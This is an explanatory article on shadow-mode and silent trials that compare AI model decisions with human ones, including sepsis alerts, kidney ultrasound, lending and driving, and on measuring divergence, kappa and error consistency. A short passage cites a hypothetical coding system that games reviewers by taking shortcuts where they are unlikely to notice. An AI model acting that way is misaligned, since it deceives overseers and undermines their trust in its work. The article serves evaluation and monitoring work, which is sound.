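# Shadow-mode comparison of AI models with human decisions: what it can and cannot reveal about misalignment

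## What a shadow run is and why a divergence has several possible causes

Shadow mode tests an AI model on real work before anyone relies on it. The model receives the same live cases as the people who do the job and records what it would have decided. Only the people's decisions take effect, so a bad decision by the model harms nobody. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live cases include a mix of patients, equipment and working habits that old datasets can miss.

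The run produces a long list of paired decisions. A divergence is a case in which the model's logged decision differs from the human's. Divergences could well result from misalignment, meaning a systematic tendency of the model to pursue something other than what its developers or users intend, but they could also result from a tired clerk's mistake, a missing test result or a damaged image file.

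### The arrangement in medicine, lending and driving

Many hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed four US health systems that had moved to a second version of one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model. The new version sent the alerts. The old one went on scoring every patient every 15 minutes in the background, where no clinician saw the result. (A purist would object that these clinicians were not working unaided, since they had the new version's alerts in front of them.)

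A lender can do the same with a new credit model. The software logs a score for each application, and the underwriter, who never sees the score, grants or refuses the loan. *MLOps and Production Deployment for Credit Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists shadow running among the strategies for deploying such models. Insurers have a version in which the existing decision-maker is a program. *champion model unchallenged* (2026), a Burning Cost blog post on insurance pricing, describes a "champion" that prices every quote while a "challenger" runs on the same inputs and produces output the customer never sees.

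In a car, the model plans while a person drives. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in a letter that it ran self-driving features in the background of customers' cars, without moving the controls, and compared them with how the drivers drove. Automotive Testing Technology International reported the letter in February 2018. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a similar "ghost mode", in which the sensors and computers run but are electronically separate from everything that moves the vehicle.

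In medicine, a shadow run is usually called a silent trial. Some silent trials involve no human decision. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where researchers predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, hid the predictions from clinicians, and scored them against the actual stays. This measured accuracy but produced no divergences, because nobody had made a forecast to compare with the predictions.

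Shadow mode differs from assisted use, in which the human sees the model's output before deciding. In the lending process that *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines, a scorecard produces a preliminary risk rating and a loan officer then adjusts it. The gap between the two ratings measures that adjustment, but the officer might have rated the borrower quite differently without seeing the scorecard's rating. Hiding the output removes automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* counts this among the advantages of running its system in shadow mode first.

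Supervised road testing also differs from a shadow run, because the model acts and the human intervenes. In *EDGAR*'s autonomous mode, the software steers, accelerates and brakes within fixed limits, and a safety driver can override it. The test log records interventions (a switch back to manual driving is a "disengagement"), whereas a shadow log records both the model's and the human's decision for every situation.

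### Misalignment and error

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users, particular communities or society intend. Other definitions vary, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that they share the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or do not want. The word "propensity" matters for a shadow run because one bad decision is not enough to establish a propensity.

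Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. A harmful output is misaligned if the reason for it lies in the model or its training and the designers would not endorse that reason. It is a mistake if the reason lies in circumstances the model had no information about. The paper's example of a mistake is a joke about death that would normally be funny but reaches a user at a funeral. One of its examples of misalignment is a decision-support system that rejects a disproportionate share of loan applicants from minority groups, possibly because part of the model changes the evaluation based on the applicant's protected status. An ordinary credit model that makes no plans can therefore be misaligned in this sense.

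Misalignment is harder to distinguish from mistakes when a model is not good enough at the task. DeepMind attributes mistakes to a lack of capability as well as a lack of information, but a weak model's poor rule of thumb is also internal to the model. A more workable test for someone reading a shadow log is whether the bad decisions consistently favour some other objective. Model error is any decision by the model that is worse by the agreed objective, given the information available at the time, so a model can make many errors while pursuing the right objective.

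A model can also agree with people while aiming at the wrong target. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was supposed to warn of sepsis before it set in. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The test used the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted, 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and 0.47 when scores from after staff had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test were also excluded.

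Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". It could learn this because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and clinicians order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. Records are also thinner that early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. But when Wong and colleagues put the second version through a similar test, its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any of the four health systems, so thin records are unlikely to be the full explanation. The first version was a logistic regression, which nobody would say has a goal, but a comparison that rewarded agreement with clinicians would still have scored it well for following them.

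DeepMind's paper describes a more worrying hypothetical version, in which developers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes go live. The system learns to get changes accepted, which is close to writing good code but not identical. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice, so its record of agreement with them would look excellent.

### Seven causes of a divergence

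When a particular divergence turns up, there are at least seven explanations to consider.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model's decision was worse by the agreed objective, given the information available at the time | Expert reviewers who see that information, but not who decided what, prefer the human's decision |
| Human error | The human's decision was worse by the same standard | The same reviewers prefer the model's decision, perhaps most often for cases from busy shifts |
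| Value disagreement | Both sides would accept the same facts and probabilities but weigh the outcomes differently | The two sides' risk estimates match, and the divergences mostly run in one direction |
| Different information | One side had a relevant fact that the other lacked | The divergence disappears once both sides have the same facts |
| Human inconsistency | The same person, or an equally qualified colleague, might have decided the case the other way | Repeat human decisions on the same case differ from one another |
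| Several acceptable answers | More than one decision serves the objective | Reviewers accept both decisions |
| Fault in logging or matching | The model received damaged or late input, or the log paired the wrong records | Divergences cluster at one site, date or file format and vanish when engineers rerun the model on correct input |

Misalignment is a pattern across cases, so the table has no separate row for it. It might appear as model errors that all go in the same direction, or as a difference in values that nobody chose. It might also produce no divergences as long as the unintended and intended objectives lead to the same decisions.

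The traces in the right-hand column overlap, and a fault in the data can produce nearly any of them. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged all 523 kidneys at the team's chosen cut-off, including the 387 without an obstruction. From the log alone, the model could have been useless, or it could have given extreme weight to avoiding missed cases.

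The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. But giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUROC on the same kidneys rose to about 0.85.

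Missing information is harder to catch, because it may never have entered any file. DeepMind's paper notes that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so a model that works from the digital record can lack something everyone on the ward knows. Its decision may be the best one available on that record and still look foolish to a reviewer who was there. Hindsight similarly distorts the reviewer's judgement. Karandeep Singh, a researcher who has studied the Epic model, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that sepsis can be certain after the fact but unclear as it unfolds. If a patient later proves to have sepsis, a doctor who held back treatment did not necessarily err, and neither did a model that gave a low score. The definitions of model error and human error therefore both refer to the information available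 at the time.

### Why the divergence rate cannot tell them apart

The divergence rate is the first number that most people will compute from a shadow log, and it adds all seven causes together. Even with only two of them in play it says little. Take a yes-or-no decision with one right answer and a clean log. Let *m* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *h* the share the human gets wrong, and *b* the share both get wrong. On a yes-or-no question two wrong answers agree, so the divergence rate is

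*d* = (*m* − *b*) + (*h* − *b*) = *m* + *h* − 2*b*.

Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of cases and the human in 10%, and their errors are independent, so that *b* is 0.2%. The divergence rate is then 11.6%. It would also be 11.6% if the model were wrong in 10% of cases and the human in 2%. A model that never erred would diverge from a human with a 10% error rate in 10% of cases, while a model that made exactly the same errors as that human would never diverge. Treating a low divergence rate as a sign of safety would therefore favor the model that repeats the human's errors over the one that makes none.

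*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) shows this mixture of causes in real data from home-care scheduling, although the incumbent was a model, not a person. The paper compares a small language model with the larger one whose decisions it learned to reproduce. The models approve or reject caregivers for an "outreach", a round of contacts. They differed in 77 of 880 cases, just under 9%. In a blinded review, a professional scheduler sided with the small model in 48 of the 77 and with the production decision in 29. Treating the production decisions as correct would have meant counting all 77 as the new model's errors.

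The scheduler also reviewed a sample of the cases in which the models agreed. By the scheduler's judgement, the small model's rate of wrong approvals was 0.273, against 0.199 for the production decisions, while its rate of wrong rejections was far lower, 0.024 against 0.098. The 77 disagreements are too few to account for all these wrong approvals, so the two models must have shared many of them, and a list of divergences would leave out the shared ones. Some of them may not have been errors, since the researchers say that humans generally add fewer caregivers to an outreach than language models do, even when every caregiver is a good fit. That could be a difference in values, or there could be several acceptable answers, and we can't tell which from one scheduler's verdicts.

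### The state of practice in medicine

Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues reviewed how these trials are run in medicine in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026). They searched three databases for silent evaluations of medical AI published between 2015 and 2025, starting from 891 articles and including 75. The studies differed widely in what they called a silent evaluation, why they ran one and what they reported. The great majority gave technical measures such as the AUROC or the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical truth on site, and those checks varied considerably in thoroughness.

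When explaining divergences, the missing checks matter more than the untidy terminology. An AUROC summarises how well scores line up with a label, but it can't be used to tell whether a mismatch came from the model, the clinician or the file format. Tikhomirov said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used metrics "that weren't clinically useful" and others reported the bare minimum.

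The reviewers found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care, and a later review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describes the practice as variable and not yet standardised. An international consortium, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is working on guidance. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced the project in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* and argued that silent trials can test much more than accuracy, including fairness to local patient groups and whether the tool fits the workflow. Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts an AI tool.

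## Setting up the run so that divergences can be interpreted

Silent trials have no formal guidelines, so each team has to design its own and make most of the choices before the first case. If the log doesn't record which version of the model produced a score, or what the doctor knew when deciding, nobody can reconstruct that information later.

A project at Imperial College London combines most of these choices in one protocol. Its AI Clinician suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The developers trained the system with reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions most likely to lead to a good eventual outcome, in this case survival. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that they used the records of 17,083 patients in Boston.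 For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses for that state.

The registry entry for the shadow run is Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. At two London hospital trusts, the doctors on duty treat patients without seeing the system's suggestions, while other senior intensive-care doctors assess those suggestions. Imperial's *AI Clinician XP1* records a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 and describes a planned second stage in four intensive care units, where clinicians would see the suggestions. Imperial appears not to have published any results from the shadow stage, so the protocol is useful as a design but provides no evidence about the quality of the suggested doses.

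### Defining the decision and freezing the model

Whether a model "agrees with the doctors about sepsis" depends on what counts as one decision. The Epic Sepsis Model produces a new score every few minutes, while a doctor might make a handful of decisions about a patient in a day. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the model on 31,951 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 counting every score separately. Both figures are valid, but the second is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to respond to the score on the screen.

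The human decision also needs a definition. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet formal criteria such as Sepsis-3, whereas a doctor decides when to treat. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that raised its alert exactly at Sepsis-3 onset would therefore alert an average of seven hours after these clinicians would have started treatment, and the log would record many divergences that didn't reflect a mistake by either the model or the clinicians.

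If the model produces a score, the team also has to choose the cut-off that turns it into a decision. A cut-off from one hospital may not suit another. Wong and colleagues found that the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. The AI Clinician suggests a dose directly, but the team still has to decide how large a difference in dose counts as a divergence.

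Repeated cases can inflate the number of divergences. The 523 kidneys in the Toronto silent trial were observations from 150 patients, because children came back for further scans, and Kwong and colleagues treated each scan as independent. One unusual kidney can therefore produce several divergences. A patient identifier in the log lets the analyst group divergences by patient.

The model should then stay the same until the run ends. If the developers patch it in the third week, the log will contain two models' decisions under one name. A language model's version includes its prompt, tools and settings as well as the underlying model, which a vendor may update without much notice. Models with the same version number can also differ between sites. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned the new Epic model on their own past patients, so "version 2" was a slightly different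 model at each.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose putting every new version through its own checks, including a shadow stage. When they tested this on upgrades to a simulated robot arm, shadow running revealed 40% of the upgrades' regressions, which sandbox tests had not shown. The percentage comes from a simulation with 15 random seeds, so it probably won't carry over to hospitals or banks, but the result is a reason not to rely on version 1.0's shadow record when assessing version 1.1.

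### Giving both sides the same information

Ideally the model and the human would decide from the same facts at the same moment, but this is rarely possible when the human can examine the patient in person. Engineers can instead save the model's exact inputs with a timestamp, along with the time of the human decision and whatever the human had on screen. They can then rerun the model on the record as it stood when the human decided and check whether the two still diverge.

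The AI Clinician protocol adds a second human to the comparison. An off-duty doctor reviews pseudonymised patient data, recommends a dose, sees the AI's dose, and then recommends a dose again. The log also includes the dose the duty doctor gave the patient. The off-duty doctor and the AI both work from recorded data, so bedside information is less likely to explain a gap between their doses. If they agree with each other but the duty doctor gave a different dose, the duty doctor may well have known something that was not recorded.

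Imperial College London also planned to log what percentage of the essential and optional data fields was available around the clock, how long the system took to respond, and how often it froze or dropped out. These details determine which cases the comparison covers. The second Epic model, for instance, can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a complete blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before a usable score existed, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Clinicians still had to make decisions about those patients, so a shadow log should count them as cases in which the model produced no usable score. Dropping them makes the model look more useful than it was.

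### Contaminated inputs

Giving the model the whole record creates a different problem, which researchers call label leakage. The record contains signs of the human decision being compared, so the model may agree with clinicians partly because it detects what they already suspected. The first Epic model could do this because it used antibiotics as a predictor.

Besides the AUROC, Kamran and colleagues measured how many sepsis cases the model flagged at each of their three cut-off times, counting a score of six or higher as a flag because that was Michigan's own alert threshold.

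| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Evaluations usually stop at the middle row. That isn't early enough, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Counting only scores from before fluids were ordered left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.61, but counting only scores from before blood cultures were ordered reduced it to 0.53. Clinicians may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if the model's scores reflected their suspicion.

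Predicting earlier is also harder, whatever the inputs. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from predicting earlier with less data, and about 0.06 from relying on what clinicians had done. The split is approximate, since the two models differ in other ways and a nursing score can reflect a nurse's worry. Still, the contamination effect seems smaller than one would infer from the 0.47 alone.

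A late alert has little value even if it is correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* covered 145,885 visits and found that alerts from the model's first version had a median lead time of 0 minutes.

The result of such a test can depend on how researchers define sepsis, so the test is worth repeating with more than one definition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, excluding scores from after culture and antibiotic orders lowered the AUROC slightly under one definition and not at all under two others.

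A team can run the same checks on its own shadow log. It can count agreement only on outputs the model produced before the first trace of human action, compare the model with a simple one that can't see such traces, or blank out the suspect inputs and rerun the same cases. If agreement drops sharply, the model was probably relying on traces of the human decisions it was being compared with.

This matters most if the organisation later removes the human step. Suppose a hospital, impressed by the top row of the table, let the alert decide who gets a blood culture. No culture order would then come before the alert, so the model would lose one of its main predictors. The bottom row, where it caught one sepsis case in five, is a better guide to how it would perform. Even that figure could be too high, because staff who rely on an alert might examine patients less often and record less. An insurer's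 fraud model has the same weakness if its inputs include a claims handler's referral to investigators.

The outcome labels can also depend on the human decisions being compared with the model's. Wong and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as having had sepsis. If the model also missed that patient, both the model and the clinicians would be scored as correct.

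### Keeping the output away from people and other systems

People change their decisions when they see a model's suggestion. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a simulation in which physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's dose. In the AI Clinician protocol, the dose the reviewer chooses before seeing the AI's is therefore the one to compare with it, and the change from the reviewer's first dose to the second measures the AI's influence. Doctors in a study at Cedars-Sinai could see the AI's advice, which makes their agreement with it harder to interpret.

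Hiding the model's predictions from clinicians may not be enough to keep their decisions independent of it. In the Toronto kidney trial, a separate research team recorded the predictions and the clinical team was blind to them. But Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who led the clinic, also oversaw the model, and over time she found that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the share of children with swollen kidneys whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. Her team attributes the fall to her exposure to the model, an effect it calls "induced belief revision." One clinician's record can't rule out other explanations, but if the team is right, her decisions were moving toward the model's predictions during a supposedly silent trial, and divergences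 would have become rarer without any improvement in the model.

The team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure, especially where one person provides most of the care. In practice, the people who build the model or label its data should not also decide the cases. If a small clinic can't avoid this, the log should at least identify those people's decisions, so an analyst can see whether those decisions drift toward the model's faster than their colleagues' do.

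Another system's live alerts can also affect the comparison. Wong and colleagues warned that alerts from the new Epic model might have affected the timing of clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders help define sepsis, the change could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level at all four health systems, which is somewhat reassuring. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial with a neater arrangement. The same sepsis algorithm ran on every ward, but only staff on the intervention wards saw its alerts, so the control wards in effect provided a shadow run alongside the live one.

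The output also has to stay out of other systems. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* specifies that shadow outputs should not enter the medical record. If they did, a clinician could come across them, or the model could treat its own earlier output as a new fact about the patient. An AI agent needs stricter limits because it can affect other systems before it gives a recommendation. A lending agent that orders a credit report can leave an inquiry on the applicant's file, even if nobody reads its recommendation. The team can replace tools that have such effects with dummies that only record the request, but then the agent doesn't see what the request would have returned.

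### Recording reasons and settling the criteria

A reviewer can't tell why a model and a clinician chose different doses from a log that contains only the doses. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, showed intensive-care staff the case of a 45-year-old woman with sepsis. Ten hours into treatment, the AI Clinician suggested about twice the fluid she had received and a quarter of the vasopressor dose. One nurse objected to the extra fluid because the patient was passing little urine and might become overloaded. Another could not see why the AI kept a minimum vasopressor dose after blood pressure had reached its target. The first objection is a medical reason that a reviewer could check, while the second might point to a fault in the model or to something the nurse had missed.

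Recording confidence also helps, because a divergence means less if the doctor was close to choosing the other option than if both sides were certain. The AI Clinician's reviewers rate each suggestion on a five-step scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high", with "likely appropriate" in the middle, which separates firm objections from mild ones. For a model, the log should keep the raw score as well as the decision. Asking people for reasons takes time and may make them more careful than usual, so a busy service might do so in only a random sample of cases, which should be drawn before anyone knows where the model disagreed.

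The team should record the objective and the criteria for success in a dated document before looking at any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide afterward that whatever the model did well was what mattered. The AI Clinician's registered plan specifies the median difference between the AI's doses and the reviewers', the spread of those differences, and the proportion of suggestions in each step of the scale. It doesn't specify how small a difference would be good enough. Large overdoses and large underdoses can also cancel out and leave the median near zero, though they would show up in the spread.

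The plan also cites earlier work in which mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the AI's, and rose as the doses diverged. This pattern is a weak basis for treating closeness to the AI as a measure of success, because the sickest patients may need unusual doses and are more likely to die whatever dose they get.

### What the kidney trial caught

Kwong and colleagues place the silent trial second in a three-stage roadmap, after developers have built a model on existing data and before a clinical trial in which the model influences care. Their questions for this stage cover changes in the data, differences between patient groups, whether the tool fits into the clinic's work, and what patients and staff think of it.

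Because a missed obstruction could be especially harmful, the clinical experts agreed on a cut-off meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, and the team used earlier data to set it. In the silent trial, the faulty model flagged every kidney, so it caught 100% of the obstructed ones. A rule requiring only that the model catch 90% would have passed it, even though it could not distinguish obstructed kidneys from unobstructed ones. The fault was obvious only because the team also checked how many unobstructed kidneys the model correctly left unflagged, which was none.

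Correcting the image format restored most of the lost AUROC, but at the agreed cut-off the model still flagged roughly two-thirds of the unobstructed kidneys. A team that looked only at the AUROC might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers had used the first silent trial to find the fault and choose the repair, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial with 711 observations. This time the AUROC was 0.91, and the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. The 54% figure masks a difference between sides, since the model cleared 60% of unobstructed cases when the swelling was on the right but only 48% when it was on the left.

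A survey helped to check the model's objective. Of the 44 patients and families who responded, 34 said they most wanted to know whether the child would need surgery, which is what the model was meant to predict. But "obstruction" in this study meant that a surgeon eventually operated, and surgeons' judgement and families' preferences vary. A model that matched this label perfectly would also predict any unnecessary operations.

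### How faults in the set-up show in the log

| Fault | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Wrong file format or unit | Nearly every score falls on one side of the cut-off, often at one site or from one date |
| Late or missing data | Input timestamps lag behind the human decisions, and cases without a score bunch at particular hours |
| Inputs that contain human actions | Scores jump soon after an order or referral, and accuracy is poor before it |
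| Model output leaking to operators | Divergences become rarer although the model is frozen, especially among staff who work on it |
| Unrecorded change of version | Scores shift on one date, and rerunning an old input gives a different answer |
| Repeat cases counted separately | A few patients or customers account for many of the divergences |
| Side effects getting through | Other systems contain entries, messages or inquiries from the model's account |

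## Measuring agreement against how far people agree with each other

Once those faults are fixed, an analyst can calculate the raw agreement, which is the share of cases where the model and the human made the same decision. It equals one minus the divergence rate. A raw agreement of 88% could be good or poor, depending on how often the two would match by chance, which the analyst can estimate from the log, and how often two competent people would match on the same cases, which takes extra work to find out.

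### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Chance produces the most agreement when one of the decisions is rare. Suppose a model and a doctor each flag 5% of patients independently and at random, regardless of their health. Both flag the same patient in 0.25% of cases and neither flags the patient in 90.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the formula as

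κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the two decided independently, each saying yes as often as they actually do. For a yes-or-no decision, *p*ₑ is the product of the two shares of yes plus the product of the two shares of no. Kappa is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as luck would produce. A model and a doctor who agree in 95% of cases have a kappa of 0.90 if each flags half the patients, but only 0.47 if each flags 5%.

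The two measures can differ widely. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model separately marked which of 17 types of error occurred in recorded runs of AI agents. The two people agreed on 86.8% of these judgements, but chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, so their kappa was only 0.47. The model's kappa with the people was 0.54, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't establish that the model agreed with the people better than they agreed with each other.

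Kappa also falls when one side flags more cases than the other. If a model flags 10% of patients and the doctor 5%, kappa can't exceed 0.64, even if the model flags every patient the doctor does. A team that lowers the cut-off to avoid missed cases may therefore lower kappa without making the model worse at ranking patients. It's safer to report kappa with the four underlying counts (both flagged, neither flagged, only the model flagged, and only the doctor flagged).

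### Measuring the human benchmark

The team can measure how far people agree by having a second qualified person decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the first decision or the model's. It should also have some people decide their own earlier cases again, once they are unlikely to remember them. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* uses the terms inter-rater reliability for agreement between people and intra-rater reliability for one person's consistency over time. A language model's outputs can also vary from run to run, so the team should rerun some cases through the model.

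The repeat cases give an estimate of the lowest divergence rate any model could achieve. Suppose a doctor gives a different yes-or-no answer in 10% of repeats. A model that always gave that doctor's more usual answer would still diverge from the doctor in 5% to 10% of cases. The figure is near 5% if the doctor has the same small chance of slipping on every case, and near 10% if the inconsistency comes from a few cases that the doctor decides almost at random.

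Organisations tend to underestimate how much their own people differ. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a "noise audit" at two financial services firms. Managers prepared realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other each put a dollar amount on two to four of them. Everyone at a firm did this on the same day, to stop news of the exercise from spreading, and none of them knew the study was about consistency. The researchers took the difference between each pair of answers as a percentage of the pair's average, so $9,000 and $11,000 differ by 20%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. People with five or more years on the job agreed no more closely.

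Kahneman later wrote a book on noise with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the book gives median differences of 55% among an insurer's underwriters and 43% among its claims adjusters. It distinguishes level noise (some people are stricter than others across the board), pattern noise (people react differently to particular cases) and occasion noise (the same person varies from one day to the next). In a shadow log, level noise would make the divergence rate change with whoever is on duty. Occasion noise is visible only in the repeats, and it can be considerable. The earlier article by Kahneman and his co-authors cites software developers whose time estimates for the same task, made on two different days, differed by 71% on average.

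This kind of audit doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it is useful for decisions such as drug doses, where the best choice is often unknown. In the Imperial College simulation of intensive care, 38 physicians prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for sepsis patients before seeing any AI suggestion. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that their prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that the doses of 19 physicians differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour for fluid and 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressor.

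Those distances provide a scale for judging a gap between a physician and an AI. Some of the AI suggestions in the simulation were deliberately unsafe. After seeing one of these, the physicians settled on doses that were on average 155 ml an hour from the AI's for fluid and 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute from it for vasopressor. The fluid gap is within the ordinary human spread, so an analyst who looked only at fluid would have noticed nothing. The vasopressor gap is more than seven times the ordinary distance. (An unsafe suggestion could be extreme in just one of the drugs, and the physicians may have moved toward the AI's dose after seeing it, so a true shadow log might show larger gaps.)

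On some tasks that involve judgement, several language models now agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. For *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts graded AI answers to 101 professional tasks against a list of criteria, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. Two of the three models that graded the same answers had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts. This level of agreement is a reasonable goal for a model, but it does not mean that the model is as accurate as the experts.

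### Why a model that agrees more can be less accurate

If two people are each right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, with independent errors, both are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree in 82%. A perfect model agrees with each of them in 90% of cases. A model that copies all of the first person's decisions agrees with that person in 100% of cases and is right in 90%.

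| Compared with the first person | Accuracy | Raw agreement | Kappa if the right answer is yes in half of cases | Kappa if it is yes in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Copying model | 90% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Higher agreement can therefore go with lower accuracy. Kappa doesn't fix this, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. A kappa also means little without a benchmark. In the last column, which assumes that people are right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, a perfect model would score 0.43, and someone who hadn't measured the kappa between people, which is 0.25, might well reject the model.

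The second person's decisions reveal which model is copying, because the copying model agrees with that person in only 82% of cases and the perfect model agrees in 90%. This works only if the analyst keeps the two comparisons separate, because averaged over both people, the copying model scores 91% and the perfect model 90%. It also helps if the benchmark includes people whose past decisions were not in the model's training data.

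The formula for the divergence rate, *d* = *m* + *h* − 2*b*, also implies that the model can agree with a person more often than that person is right only if the person shares more than half of the model's errors (*b* > *m*/2). If a team knows its underwriters are right about 90% of the time and sees 96% agreement, it can conclude that the model has inherited some of their mistakes or makes them for the same reasons.

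### Whether the errors fall on the same cases

The 82% figure assumed independent errors, but errors tend to overlap because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose the two people are still right 90% of the time but are both wrong in 5% of cases. They then agree in 90% of cases. An analyst who assumed independence would infer from that agreement rate that each was right about 95% of the time.

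Error consistency measures this overlap. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann's *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it for comparing people with image-recognition models. The analyst marks every decision as right or wrong and calculates kappa on the marks, which shows whether two deciders fail on the same cases more often than expected from their accuracies. For the two people just described, the expected agreement is 0.82 and the observed agreement 0.90, so error consistency is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Klein and colleagues proved that, for two equally accurate deciders, this is as if one copied 44% of the other's answers and decided the rest independently.

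In the worked example, error consistency with the first person is 1 for the copying model and 0 for the perfect one, so it distinguishes the two models that agreement ranked in the wrong order. But it requires knowing the right answers, which are often in dispute. It is also capped when accuracies differ. A model that is right 98% of the time can't score above 0.31 with a person who is right 90% of the time, however similarly they reason. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even 400 cases leave a margin about 0.2 wide, and they recommend at least 1,000 cases, with accuracy no higher than 90%. Many shadow runs will have too few cases or too high an accuracy to meet those recommendations.

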